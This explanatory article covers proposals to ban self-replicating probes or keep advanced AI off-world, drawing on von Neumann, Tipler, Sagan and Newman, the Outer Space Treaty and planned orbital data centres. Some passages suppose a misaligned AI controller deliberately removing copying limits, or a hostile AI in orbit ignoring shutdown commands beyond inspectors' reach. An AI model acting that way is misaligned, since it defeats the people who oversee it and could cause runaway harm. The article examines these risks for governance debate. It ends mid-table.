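# Proposals to ban self-replicating spacecraft or keep advanced AI on Earth

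## What a self-replicating spacecraft is and what space law already says

A self-replicating probe is a spacecraft that can build working copies of itself from materials it finds, for example on an asteroid or a moon. Many writers call it a von Neumann probe, after the Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out the logic of self-copying machines in the 1940s. Some writers argue for a ban on launching such probes, either permanently or until governments have agreed how to control them. Others argue for an Earth-bound rule, which would forbid placing AI systems above a stated capability, or the computers to run them, off-world (anywhere beyond Earth, including Earth orbit). Neither kind of ban appears to be in force anywhere.

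The proposals rely mainly on a treaty, government launch licences, and limits on automated manufacturing beyond Earth. Any of these would need a definition of the machine it forbids and would have to be compatible with the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, whose parties include nearly every country that launches rockets into orbit.

### Von Neumann's universal constructor

Von Neumann set out his idea in lectures in 1948 and 1949. He wanted to know how complicated a machine must be before it can build another machine at least as complicated as itself. Most machines make things much simpler than themselves, as a stamping press does when it makes car doors. There was also a logical puzzle, because a machine that builds from a plan and then passes the plan on to its copy seems to need a plan that includes a drawing of the plan, with another drawing inside that one, and so on forever.

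His design has four parts:

- a constructor, which reads instructions and builds whatever they describe;
- the instructions themselves, on a tape;
- a copier, which duplicates any tape;
- a controller, which switches the constructor and the copier on and off in the right order. The university notes *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* compare it to an operating system.

In the version the notes describe, the copier makes three copies of the tape and destroys the original. The constructor uses one copy to build a new constructor, copier and controller, and this uses up the tape. The controller gives the second copy to the new machine, which can then start working by itself. The parent keeps the third copy so that it can repeat the process. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes a version that has the same result, but in which the machine builds its offspring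 before it copies the instructions.

The puzzle disappears because the tape describes the machinery but not itself. The constructor follows the tape as instructions, while the copier duplicates it without needing to interpret it. Living cells use DNA in the same two ways, although von Neumann gave his lectures before anyone had discovered DNA's structure. Copying mistakes matter a good deal for control, because the offspring gets a changed tape and can pass the change on to its own offspring. Von Neumann wanted changes to be inherited because he was trying to explain how machines could evolve and grow more complex.

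Von Neumann assumed that the machine's parts already existed. In his first version, the machine moves about in a store of components, of as few as eight kinds, picks out what it needs and puts it together. He found this hard to analyse with mathematical precision, so he replaced it with a grid of squares, each in one of 29 states, which change state according to fixed rules. *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), which Arthur Burks completed after von Neumann's death, describes the grid.

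No one implemented von Neumann's self-reproducing machine until 1994, when Umberto Pesavento and Renato Nobili wrote a version as a computer program. They extended von Neumann's rules to simplify the design, as Pesavento explains in *An Implementation of von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*. The machine occupied 6,329 squares and its tape 145,315. One replication required about 63 billion steps, so many that they had not seen the machine finish a copy when they published the design.

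### From thought experiment to spacecraft design

*From Idea to Reality*, a book chapter on the machines of this period, distinguishes logical self-reproduction, which happens in software, from physical self-reproduction, which happens in hardware and brings extra difficulties. A physical replicator has to dig up and refine raw material, cast and wire parts, and power itself, whereas von Neumann's grid supplied the program with everything it needed.

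In 1956 Edward Moore, another mathematician, proposed solar-powered machines on the seashore that could copy themselves from air, water and soil, and that people could harvest for parts. The physicist Freeman Dyson applied the idea to space in a 1970 lecture. He imagined a self-replicating system on Saturn's moon Enceladus that would also build solar-sail ships to carry ice to Mars.

Robert Freitas published the first quantitative engineering study of a self-replicating probe in 1980. He started from Project Daedalus, an existing design for an uncrewed starship, and added the subsystems that replication would require. His probe carries a factory of about 443 tonnes to a distant site, and the factory does the replicating. It spends 500 years there making copies of itself to build up industrial capacity, and the resulting complex then builds new probes, each carrying one such factory.

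NASA, the US space agency, ran a study of a self-replicating Moon factory in the summer of the same year. In that design, mobile machines use large mirrors to focus sunlight and melt the lunar soil into a hard floor. Robotic loaders strip-mine more soil, and a chemical plant refines it, mostly with acid. A casting robot pours molten rock or metal into plaster moulds to make parts. Larger machines with manipulator arms then assemble the parts into another factory, under a canopy of solar cells.

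The initial package, which engineers call a seed factory, is the smallest set of machines that can grow into a full factory using local materials. How far it can grow without help depends on its closure, the share of its parts, by mass, that it can make itself. A factory with 95% closure makes 95 tonnes of each 100-tonne copy, and the other 5 tonnes have to come from Earth. Microchips are the standard example of an imported part, and the NASA group conceded that shipping them from Earth might be more practical than making them on the Moon. In 2021, Olivia Borgue and Andreas Hein published a concept for a probe with 70% closure.

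A percentage by mass can mislead in both directions. Chips weigh very little, so a factory with 99.9% closure may still stop when its stock of chips runs out. The percentage also leaves out energy and control. For example, a workshop of about a dozen different machine tools can make nearly all of its own parts, but only if people run it.

No machine yet replicates itself from raw materials. Companies now announce plans that point in that direction, lunar factories among them.

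### What is not a self-replicating probe

A self-replicating probe is easy to confuse with three other technologies, and a rule written for one may fail to cover the others or include them by accident.

An ordinary autonomous spacecraft makes decisions without waiting for ground control but does not build hardware. Examples include a Mars rover that picks its own route and an orbital data centre, which is a satellite or group of satellites carrying computing hardware used to run or train AI. There are only as many of these craft as people choose to launch, however capable their software is.

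An off-world factory that makes other goods, such as propellant, solar panels or structural beams, does not add to the number of factories, and its total output grows linearly. The difference between such a factory and a replicator can be small, because the constructor in von Neumann's design builds whatever the tape describes. A factory versatile enough to make and assemble all of its own components may lack only the instructions to do so, which its owners can send by radio. Someone who inspected only the hardware before launch might find no difference.

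AI software that copies itself between computers replicates only information. Each copy needs an existing computer, and copying takes about as long as a file transfer. Computer viruses have done this for decades. Beyond Earth, such software could spread only to machines that people had put there. However, every self-replicating probe needs a controller, and an advanced AI is an obvious candidate. The two proposals therefore overlap only partly, since a ban on self-replicating probes would not cover an AI in an orbital data centre, and a rule keeping advanced AI on Earth would not cover a replicator that ran on simple software.

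### Growth by doubling

Worry about replicators comes largely from their potential for exponential growth. Suppose a 100-tonne seed factory builds one complete copy of itself each year, and every copy does the same. After *t* years there are 2^*t* units, with a total mass of 100 × 2^*t* tonnes.

| Years | Units | Total mass (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 |
| 5 | 32 | 3,200 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 102,400 |
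| 15 | 32,768 | about 3.3 million |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 105 million |

After ten years the population weighs about as much as a large aircraft carrier. Ten years later it weighs a thousand times as much, and half of that mass was built within the previous year.

This is an illustration, not an engineering forecast. It assumes that every unit works and never wears out, that each copy starts at once and is as fast as its parent, and that ore and power are always available. It also assumes full closure, or a supply of imported parts that doubles every year as the factories do. The result depends heavily on the doubling time. If a copy takes two years instead of one, the total after 20 years is 1,024 units instead of about a million. Freitas allowed his factory five centuries to build up its capacity.

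The need for imported parts would slow exponential growth early. With a closure of 90%, each copy needs 10 tonnes from Earth, so a million copies need more than 10 million tonnes, half of it in the final year. If rockets could deliver only 10,000 tonnes a year, the population could grow by at most 1,000 units a year, and growth would become linear.

Even with full closure, local supplies of materials and energy eventually limit growth. Bulk material is plentiful at first, since a rocky asteroid one kilometre across has a mass of roughly a billion tonnes, ten times the total in the table. Particular elements run short much sooner. A 2004 design study for a lunar replicator, supported by NASA's Institute for Advanced Concepts, found that growth depended most on chlorine, which the factory needed to extract aluminium and which is very rare in lunar soil. Energy also limits growth, because twice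 as many factories need twice the area of solar collectors.

Transport also limits growth. Once a site is crowded, new factories can go only at its edge. If the edge advances at a steady speed, the site's area grows with the square of time. It quadruples between year 10 and year 20, whereas unrestricted yearly doubling would multiply the number of factories by 1,024. A realistic curve would rise steeply and then flatten, but nobody can say where without a detailed design and a particular site.

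### What the Outer Space Treaty requires

The Outer Space Treaty entered into force on 10 October 1967, when no one was close to building such a factory. Its 17 articles, reprinted in United Nations (2002), don't mention self-replication or AI. Article I allows all states to explore and use outer space, and Article II bars them from claiming any of it as territory. Article IV forbids placing nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, on celestial bodies or elsewhere in space. Articles VI to IX set out states' duties when they explore and use space, and these bear most directly on the proposals.

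Article VI makes every state responsible for its national activities in space, whether a government agency or a private company carries them out. Private activities require "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party". A company therefore needs some government's approval, and that government must keep supervising after the launch, with no end date. The article does not specify which state is "appropriate" when a company based in one country launches from another, or what supervision must involve. Governments have to settle both points in their own law.

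Article VII makes a state liable for damage if it launches an object, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. Each of these states is a launching state, so one launch can have several. They are liable for damage that the object or its component parts cause, on Earth, in the air or in space, to another party to the treaty or to that party's people and companies. The article sets no time limit and no cap on the amount.

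Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, the state that carries an object on its registry keeps jurisdiction and control over it while it is in space. Ownership does not change either, even for objects "landed or constructed on a celestial body", but that phrase appears only in the sentence on ownership. The rules on jurisdiction and liability refer to launched objects, and whether a copy built on an asteroid counts as one is an open question for anyone drafting a ban.

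Article IX obliges states to act with "due regard" to the interests of the other parties. When exploring celestial bodies, they must avoid harmfully contaminating them or harming Earth's environment with extraterrestrial matter. A state with reason to believe that a planned activity could cause potentially harmful interference with other parties' peaceful activities must hold international consultations before it goes ahead. A state that fears such interference from another party's plans may request consultations.

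The consultation clause grew out of Project West Ford, an American experiment of the early 1960s that put a belt of tiny copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals. The clause gives other states a chance to object, but it does not require the launching state to wait for their agreement. The treaty also does not define "harmful contamination".

Article XII also requires parties to open their stations, equipment and vehicles on the Moon and other celestial bodies to one another's representatives, on a reciprocal basis and with reasonable advance notice. This requirement does not cover satellites in orbit.

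The treaty has 118 parties. The UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space counted 116 at the start of 2025 in its *Status of International Agreements relating to activities in outer space* (2025), and the Dutch Treaty Database's *Treaty on principles governing the activities of States* records that Latvia and Malaysia joined later that year. The United States, Russia, China, India, Japan, France and the United Kingdom are parties. So are New Zealand and Kazakhstan, which host launch sites, and North Korea. Another 20 states have signed but not ratified the treaty, including Iran, which has put its own satellites into orbit.

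Parties do object when one of them departs from the treaty's text. When Colombia ratified the treaty in 2024, it declared that a segment of the geostationary orbit belongs to it. Ten states, including the United States and Russia, formally objected in 2025, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. Several, including the United States, added that the treaty would still apply between them and Colombia.

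Any party can propose an amendment under Article XV of the Outer Space Treaty. An amendment takes effect once a majority of the parties, currently 60 states, have accepted it, and it binds only the states that accept it. Article XVI allows a party to withdraw from the treaty on one year's notice.

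## The argument for banning self-replicating probes

The argument for banning self-replicating probes grew out of a dispute about aliens. In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler argued that humans are the only technological species in the galaxy. He reasoned that any other would eventually launch a self-replicating probe, and its copies would spread from star to star. He estimated that they would fill the galaxy within 300 million years. Earth is 15 times older than that, and nobody has found a probe, so Tipler concluded that nobody had ever launched one. He did not think cost would have stopped anyone. *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026), an article on the interstellar flight blog Centauri Dreams, quotes his point that the builders would need to make only a few probes and that the rest would follow "with no further expense to the original species".

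Tipler repeated the argument in the magazine *Physics Today*, and some readers doubted that an intelligent species would be foolish enough to build self-replicating probes. Science Frontiers' *Don't build von neumann machines* (1982) summarises their letters. The readers objected that the probes would consume huge amounts of energy and material and might turn on their makers, and that radiation in space could corrupt the probes' programs.

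The astronomer Carl Sagan and William Newman developed this objection in 1983, in *The Solipsist Approach to Extraterrestrial Intelligence*. They argued that a prudent civilisation would prevent anyone from building such machines. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (Wiley, 2011) summarises their worry that a mutation, an accidental change in a probe's instructions, might lead its descendants to destroy their makers' home world or to copy themselves without limit.

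According to *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025), Sagan and Newman also estimated that unchecked copying would produce about 10^47 probes in 150 generations, or on the order of a million years. By then the probes would have consumed the galaxy and would start to consume one another.

These numbers are hard to take literally. Starting from one machine, 150 doublings give about 10^45 machines, not 10^47. The stars of the Milky Way have a mass of roughly 10^41 kilograms, so 10^47 machines would have about a milligram of material each. Larger machines would run out of material sooner. The 443-tonne factory in Freitas's 1980 design would match the mass of the stars in fewer than 120 doublings. The time also depends on how fast the machines copy themselves, and according to Centauri Dreams, Sagan and Newman chose a much higher rate than Tipler did. A million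 years is best read as a worst case for a machine that copies as fast as it can and never lacks material.

Sagan and Newman were explaining why nobody has seen an alien probe, not drafting a rule for humans. As a case for a ban, their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Replication can escape the limits that its designers set.
2. The result could be catastrophic.
3. Nobody could recall the machines.
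4. One launch is enough.
5. Therefore people must prevent the launch.

The premises show only that launching is risky. To justify a ban, its supporters must also show that it would reduce that risk enough to outweigh what people would lose by never launching.

### Copying errors and runaway growth

As in von Neumann's design, a probe's offspring would inherit any copying errors. Most errors would break the machine, as most random changes to a computer program do. A dangerous error would have to disable the limits on copying while leaving the copying machinery intact. The altered machine would have more descendants than its relatives, and its type would become more common without anyone intending it.

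Wiley reports that Tipler had already conceded this danger, but replied that engineers, unlike evolution, can plan ahead. They can design the machine so that any altered copy fails to start, which he compared to a stillbirth. Wiley suggests that a checksum, a short number computed from a file, might be enough. The parent would compute one from its own instructions and another from the copy's, and scrap the copy if the two differed.

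Wiley supports this with comparisons to computer memory and cancer. Computer memory has to refresh every bit thousands of times a second, yet errors that go undetected and uncorrected are extremely rare. A human body goes through about 10,000 trillion cell divisions in a lifetime, yet many people never get cancer. Exploring the galaxy would take about 100 billion replications, roughly one per star, which is 1/100,000 as many. Wiley concludes that even if probes had no better safeguards than living cells, the risk of a runaway across the whole galaxy would be about 1/100,000 of one person's risk of cancer.

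The cancer comparison makes the probes look safer than they would be. Animals have evolved defences against cancer over hundreds of millions of years, while a new machine would start with only the defences its designers had thought of. One replication per star is also an underestimate, since Freitas's factory makes many copies of itself at each stop. A checksum detects only differences between the copy and the original, so it would miss any design mistake that every copy inherited. It would also miss a worn tool that was making bad parts from correct instructions.

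Wiley's reply mostly concerns civilisations at least a thousand years ahead of ours, whose probes would be intelligent enough to recognise a harmful offspring. He accepts that the fears are reasonable for contemporary human technology. He thinks Sagan and Newman were picturing a civilisation only slightly more advanced than ours that recklessly adds replication to an ordinary probe. A ban adopted in the coming decades would apply to builders of that kind, so his reply offers little reassurance.

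Copying errors might instead stop the probes from spreading. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, argues that with finite resources and lifespans, even the best probe design accumulates errors until the whole line breaks down. Each civilisation would then have only a small sphere of probes around it. That would protect distant stars, but a sphere that is small by galactic standards could still contain the Solar System.

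Ashworth (2022), in *Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes and Runaway Growth Reconsidered*, disputes the claim that self-replicating probes must fail after a certain number of generations. He considers likely growth rates, propulsion, the size of the initial industrial base, and the motives of both the launching civilisation and the machines. He concludes that the probes are a likely result of interstellar exploration and that they may spread freely across the galaxy if conditions at the start are favourable. However, probes can spread widely while still doing what their designers intended.

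A population of probes grows if it gains machines faster than it loses them. If each probe attempts three copies and half of them work, each probe produces 1.5 working copies on average, and a single probe leads to a 50th generation of about 640 million. If each probe attempts two copies and only 40% work, the average is 0.8 and the line dies out. A modest difference in reliability therefore separates a harmless failure from runaway growth, and nobody has a working replicator whose reliability could be measured.

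Mutation could also produce predators. Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand argued in 2005 that some mutant probes would feed on the others and slow the expansion. Wiley answers that predators could rarely catch their prey, because the original probes would spread outwards at top speed. A predator could attack them only when they stopped in a planetary system, and it would also have to stop to copy itself. *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* (2013) agrees that predators would have trouble because their maximum speed would be the same as their prey's, but notes that probes left behind in explored systems would be easier targets.

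*Fermi and Lotka* (2018) suggests that ordinary hazards would limit the spread of probes much as they limit the spread of living species, but it does not rule out some probes spreading widely. Errors, predators and accidents might therefore stop runaway replication, but none is reliable enough to count as a safeguard.

### Accidents, weapons and misaligned AI

Runaway replication could result from an accident, a deliberate attack, or a decision by an AI that controls the probe. The harm and the precautions that might help would differ in each case.

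The space analyst Morris Jones warns in Space Daily's *Are Self Replicating Starships Practical* that badly designed replicators, like malicious ones, could destroy everything around them. The damage from an accident would depend on what the machine could use as raw material. A replicator built to process asteroid rock in a vacuum might not work at all in Earth's air, water and stronger gravity. Its escape could destroy a valuable asteroid, or make part of space dangerous to fly through, without killing anyone. Consuming the mass of the galaxy would require far more capable machines. The Sun holds more than 99% of the Solar System's mass, nearly all of it hydrogen and helium, so the machines would have to take stars apart and build themselves out of gas.

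A self-replicating probe built as a weapon would be dangerous even if it copied itself perfectly. The novelist Charlie Stross has imagined a civilisation launching a single probe with instructions to copy itself, build giant lasers and fire on any planet that shows signs of technology. Error checking would make this probe more dangerous, because every copy would carry out the attack as planned. Wiley sets malicious builders aside because neither Tipler nor Sagan and Newman had them in mind. A ban has to cover these builders, although they are the least likely to obey it.

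The controller could also be a misaligned AI, one with goals its makers did not intend. It might remove the limits on purpose, since more machines would help it achieve almost any goal. Wiley proposes to address mutation by giving probes at least human intelligence and having them watch over their offspring. That would reduce the danger from copying errors, but safety would then depend on the controller's goals.

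*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) is more optimistic. It predicts that replication under AI control would be slow and open to audit, because a strategic AI would regard uncontrolled copying as a major risk. But an AI that prevented copies it could not control would not necessarily have any reason to respect the limits that people had set for it.

### Whether anyone could recall the machines

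A radio command travels at the speed of light and would overtake any probe, but the probe might not obey it. The fault that removed the probe's limits may also have damaged its response to commands, and a hostile controller could ignore them.

Distance would delay any attempt to stop a malfunctioning probe. If the probe were four light-years away, news of the malfunction would take four years to reach Earth, and the order to stop would take another four to reach the probe. A population that doubled every year would grow 256-fold in those eight years. At the 500-year pace of Freitas's factory, the delay would matter much less.

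A signal takes just over a second to reach the Moon, and people could send other machines to disable a faulty factory there if they acted while there were still only a few factories. The claim that nobody could recall the machines is therefore much stronger for interstellar probes than for lunar factories, although a later, faster spacecraft might catch a slow interstellar probe. Designers could also give a machine a generation limit, a built-in cap on copying that would make it stop without any command. Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe* reports that the engineer Alex Ellery favours such a limit.

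### Why one launch could be enough

The phrase "one launch is enough" combines a point about physics with a point about probability. Physically, a single working replicator could in principle do everything a thousand could, only a little later. If the population doubles every year, starting with one machine instead of 1,024 causes a delay of just ten years. *Fermi and Lotka* includes the claim that one successful effort would be enough to fill the universe, though it also expresses doubt that probes would spread so easily.

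The point about probability is that a small risk adds up over many launches. Suppose each launch has a probability *p* of causing a runaway. The chance that one launch is safe is 1 − *p*. If the launches are independent, the chance that all *N* of them are safe is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance of at least one runaway is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

With *p* = 0.001 and *N* = 1,000, this comes to 63%. Other values give the following results:

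| Risk per launch | 100 launches | 1,000 launches | 10,000 launches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | more than 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

The calculation is correct, but real launches would not be independent. If all 1,000 probes ran the same software, and only a flaw in that software could cause a runaway, either all of them would fail or none would. The chance of a runaway would then be 0.1% instead of 63%, though a failure would involve all 1,000 probes.

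Engineers would also learn from each launch, which could make the next one safer. If the risk per launch started at 1 in 1,000 and halved after every launch, the total risk would never exceed 0.2%. But the risk per launch could rise instead, for example if competitors rushed or less careful builders entered the field.

Uncertainty about *p* also affects the total risk. Suppose *p* is equally likely to be either zero or 2 in 1,000 per launch. The average is still 1 in 1,000, but the chance of a runaway over 1,000 launches is 43%, compared with 63% if *p* were known to be 1 in 1,000. Nobody has launched a self-replicating probe, so every value of *p* is a guess.

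In the online essay *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, Jordan Stone (2025) applies this kind of reasoning to a civilisation spread across the galaxy. Stone lists ten kinds of threat that might destroy such a civilisation and gives two probabilities for each. For self-replicating machines, Stone gives a 100% chance that they are physically possible and a 75% chance that they would end such a civilisation if someone released them. Neither number is the chance that someone will release them. Stone calls these numbers "best guesses" and does not derive them from data or a model.

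Stone argues that a catastrophe would become practically certain over a long enough time, even if the risk from each star system were tiny. A galactic civilisation would have millions of systems, too far apart to supervise one another, and any of them could start the disaster. The conclusion holds if the risk stays above some fixed level, but not if it keeps shrinking fast enough.

Stone concludes that people should ban interstellar travel until they have solved both these risks and the problem of governing a galaxy. The ban would cover settlers and ordinary probes as well as replicators. It appears in a list of takeaways and "hot takes" at the end of the essay, which Stone invites readers to dispute, so it is a suggestion rather than a formal proposal. Stone's most practical point is that agreement would be far easier now, while everyone who could launch anything lives on one planet, than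 after people have spread to other stars.

*The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) estimates how few launches might be enough to fill most of the universe. In its model, self-spreading technology appears in galaxies at random and independently, then expands at a constant speed and leaves no observers in the regions it has transformed. At a tenth of the speed of light, it would have filled more than 99.9% of the universe by now if one star in about 10^16 had ever produced it. The Milky Way has roughly 10^11 stars, so that is one launch per 100,000 galaxies of its size.

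That result undermines Sagan and Newman's explanation for the absence of alien probes. If one launch is enough, voluntary restraint can explain the absence only if practically every civilisation has held back. Kipping cites earlier work that calls such reasoning the "monocultural fallacy", the assumption that all civilisations behave alike. The absence of probes could equally mean that other civilisations are very rare or that replicators tend to break down, so it is weak evidence that the machines are dangerous.

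However, the case for a human ban does not depend on what aliens do. A human ban requires agreement among the few governments that control launches from Earth, which is difficult but far more plausible than restraint by every civilisation in the universe.

### The case against a ban

Defenders of self-replicating probes point first to what the probes could achieve. Freitas wrote in *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* that relatively few of them could search the entire Milky Way, given enough time. Ellery argues in *Self-replicating probes are imminent* (2022) that replication is the cheapest way to explore the galaxy and that any species capable of developing it will do so. Centauri Dreams' *Probing the Galaxy* (2022) reports Ellery's other reasons for launching, including reconnaissance, first-mover advantage, and insurance against a disaster on the home planet.

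Industry closer to Earth could benefit from self-replication much sooner. If a 100-tonne seed factory with 95% closure grew to 1,000 units, Earth would have supplied only about 5,100 of their combined 100,000 tonnes. A ban broad enough to cover lunar factories would prevent this reduction in launched mass, even though people could reach those factories quickly if something went wrong.

A ban might also leave the first launch to someone less careful, if cautious governments and companies obey it and reckless ones do not. Suppose a ban cuts the number of launches from 1,000 to 100. If each launch has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a runaway, the chance of at least one runaway falls from 63% to 9.5%. But if the remaining launches are each ten times as risky, it goes back up to 63%. An unenforced ban could therefore achieve nothing, or even increase the risk if the remaining launchers were more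 careless still. This objection has much less force against a ban that people cannot easily evade.

Some opponents would rather build a defence. Sagan and Newman themselves suggested that some civilisations might have made machines to hunt self-replicating probes. Kipping is sceptical, citing later modelling in which hunters generally did little to reduce the number of probes. Wiley's argument about predators also applies, since friendly hunters would have just as much trouble catching probes already spreading outwards.

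Defenders already in place would not need to chase hostile probes, but they would have to be at every site a probe might reach. The practical way to put them there would be to let them replicate. They would then carry the same risks of copying errors and misaligned control as the machines they were meant to stop. Inside the Solar System, spacecraft that don't replicate might be enough if they reached a runaway population of probes while it was still small.

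How much a ban would sacrifice depends greatly on how long it lasts. A 100-year pause would add only one part in three million to the 300 million years Tipler expected galactic exploration to take, while a permanent ban would mean giving up the whole project. A 100-year pause would matter much more for lunar industry, where a factory that doubled every year could grow a thousandfold in a decade. The argument that began with Sagan and Newman is therefore considerably stronger as a case for postponing interstellar replicators until people know how to control them than for banning every self-copying factory forever.

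## The argument for keeping advanced AI on Earth

The case for keeping advanced AI on Earth rests on the worry that people may be unable to inspect an AI, or switch it off, once it runs somewhere they cannot go. This worry applies even to AI that cannot copy itself, and it has become a practical question sooner than self-replication has. In November 2026 the US government approved a plan for up to a million satellites carrying AI hardware.

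### Three versions of the rule

An Earth-bound rule could take at least three forms:

- A deep-space rule would forbid any AI above a set capability from controlling a spacecraft beyond the Moon. It would not affect data centres in Earth orbit.
- An orbital computing rule would forbid large AI data centres in Earth orbit. A probe to Jupiter could still carry the most capable AI its builders could fit on board.
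- A total rule would forbid advanced AI anywhere off-world. It would cover an AI running a factory on the Moon, which would escape both of the narrower rules.

Each version needs a threshold, which could be based on what the AI can do in tests or on the computing hardware it runs on. Hardware is easier to check before launch, because the owner can send the software up later. *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), a study by the research organisation Forethought, suggests launching satellites "empty" and uploading the AI model over an encrypted link to protect it from theft.

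No government, treaty body or research group appears to have formally proposed any of the three rules, though the idea may well have come up in a little-known paper. Several published proposals come close to one of the rules.

For deep space, the closest proposal to keeping advanced AI on Earth is a set of safeguards in *Safely advancing a spacefaring humanity with artificial intelligence* (Richards, Cernev and colleagues, 2023). The paper proposes "ethical limits" on autonomy, so that people always keep a substantial role where an AI controls life support or military systems. It also calls for kill switches that shut the whole system down after a major security breach, and for fail-safes that make an AI follow simple rules or ask for human guidance in unfamiliar situations. New kinds of AI would need approval before their first use in space. Independent auditors would check a registry of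 AI capabilities, and an expert review board would work with the UN's space committee.

None of these measures would keep AI on Earth. Richards and colleagues expect AI to do much of the work in space, including mining and construction by robotic "artificial astronauts". They also warn that human oversight has limits when the AI is very complex.

The closest thing to a rule on computing in orbit is a set of formal petitions asking the US government to reject SpaceX's satellites, but the reported objections concern collisions and debris. The nearest precedents for a rule keeping all advanced AI on Earth are Stone's suggested ban on interstellar travel and the political scientist Daniel Deudney's advice to postpone settling space. Both would keep some AI on Earth as a side effect.

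### Why location might matter

On Earth, the last resort against a misbehaving AI is to enter the building and cut the power. Vishal Sharma, an AI governance advocate, argues in JURIST's *Orbital data centers and the legal vacuum threatening AI governance* (2026) that nobody can easily shut down or inspect an AI in orbit, because a regulator cannot board a satellite to audit it. Sharma proposes building monitoring programs into the hardware to prove continuously that the satellite is obeying privacy law. He does not ask for a ban and calls the move into orbit a technical necessity.

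Forethought treats the same isolation as an advantage. An orbital data centre has no staff on site, no USB ports and no maintenance visits, so stealing an AI model from it would be much harder. An inspector would face the same obstacles. The owner could still send a shutdown command, but a hostile AI might ignore it, as a hostile probe might.

Location also affects which government can act. A country can regulate any data centre on its territory, whoever owns it, and send police to enforce its decisions, but no country has territory in orbit. Sharma concludes that orbital servers would be "Legal Ghost Ships" beyond the reach of any democratic audit or subpoena.

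Putting AI servers in orbit would not free them from all national law. The legal-news site Mondaq points out that, under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, a satellite remains subject to the law of the state that registered it. Many laws also apply to the company, wherever its servers are. The European Union's data protection regulation, for example, can cover processing outside the EU.

Other governments would still lose the power to seize a computer running a dangerous AI. Brazil could seize one in São Paulo, but if it were on an American satellite, Brazil would have to complain to Washington or block the service at home instead. Companies might also register their satellites in countries with lenient rules, as many shipowners do with their ships.

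A third reason is that an AI's power supply would be harder to cut off in space. A data centre on Earth needs a grid connection or fuel deliveries, and people can stop either. A satellite in the right orbit gets almost constant sunlight, and Forethought estimates that a solar panel there produces three to five times as much energy as the same panel at a good site on Earth.

Materials are harder to obtain. Forethought assumes that an orbital data centre loses about 9% of its computing capacity each year because nobody can replace failed chips. At that rate, 62% of the original capacity is left after five years and 39% after ten. An AI cut off from Earth would gradually lose its computers unless it had off-world factories that could make chips. With such factories it might need nothing from Earth, and the worry about AI in space would then also be a worry about self-replicating machines.

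Signal delays within the Solar System are shorter than the years-long delays to an interstellar probe, but they still matter. A radio signal from Earth takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon and 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, depending on where Earth and Mars are in their orbits. An order to stop would therefore reach Mars 6 to 44 minutes after a fault there, even if controllers on Earth responded instantly.

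The same delay is also a reason to put capable AI on board. Richards and colleagues note that the Curiosity rover on Mars already chooses some of its own rock samples. A deep-space rule would therefore restrict AI where it is most useful, which is also where people are least able to intervene. In low Earth orbit the delay is only a few milliseconds, so it is no reason for an orbital computing rule.

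### Deudney's argument for staying home

Deudney argues more broadly in his 2020 book *Dark Skies* that settling space would make human extinction more likely. Law & Liberty's review of the book, *Should We Boldly Go?*, lists some of the threats he thinks expansion would increase. One is "restraint reversal", the danger that settlements beyond Earth would weaken attempts to hold back dangerous technology.

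Governments on Earth restrain some technologies through treaties, inspections and pressure on one another. A self-governing settlement on Mars would be harder to watch and pressure, and it might never have agreed to the restraints. If it developed a forbidden technology, the agreement on Earth would no longer protect anyone.

Perkovich (2022) quotes Deudney's advice that "for the foreseeable future, our best strategy is to stay home". The advice is about human expansion, not AI. Deudney supports space activities that protect Earth, such as those that help with nuclear security or the environment.

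Critics doubt that staying on Earth would help much. The Space Review faults Deudney for not comparing each threat with and without space settlements. Another review, Centauri Dreams' *Dark Skies* (2020), argues that restricting space expansion will not prevent the technologies Deudney fears, such as nanotechnology, which companies and countries are already developing for use on Earth.

This is a good reply to anyone who expects an Earth-bound rule to stop people from building dangerous AI, but a weaker reply to the argument about restraint, which concerns what happens after governments have agreed to hold a technology back. A settlement can't undermine an agreement that doesn't exist, but once there is one, a single settlement outside it could matter a great deal.

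Deudney's argument applies less well to satellites, because the company that owns them is on Earth and remains subject to at least one government. The argument becomes much stronger if people establish space settlements that can govern and supply themselves, which nobody is close to doing.

### Data centres already planned for orbit

The US government is moving in the opposite direction from a rule that would keep advanced AI on Earth. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites to use radio frequencies, was reviewing four applications for orbital data centres in early October 2026, according to Mondaq. The largest, from SpaceX, was for up to a million satellites. The others were for about 100,000, 88,000 and 51,600. Forethought attributes the application for 88,000 to the startup Starcloud and the one for 51,600 to Jeff Bezos's company Blue Origin.

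The FCC approved SpaceX's application on 25 November 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026) reports that Amazon's satellite business, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society had petitioned against it. The concerns it quotes from the FCC's filing are "collision risk, disposal failures, and casualty risk", none of which is about who could control or shut down the AI. Bloomberg's *SpaceX Receives Government Approval to Launch Space Data Centers* (2026) reports that Blue Origin was still waiting for a decision that day.

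The approval is narrower than the headlines suggest. The satellites will communicate mainly by laser, and TechRadar's *FCC clears SpaceX's 1-million-satellite Starmind constellation* explains that the decision covers radio frequencies for backup links and emergency commands. International Business Times UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan* (2026) adds that SpaceX must file a final debris plan before it deploys any satellites above 600 kilometres. The company also has to meet these deadlines or lose the authorisation:

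| Deadline (25 November) | Satellites in operation |
|---|---|
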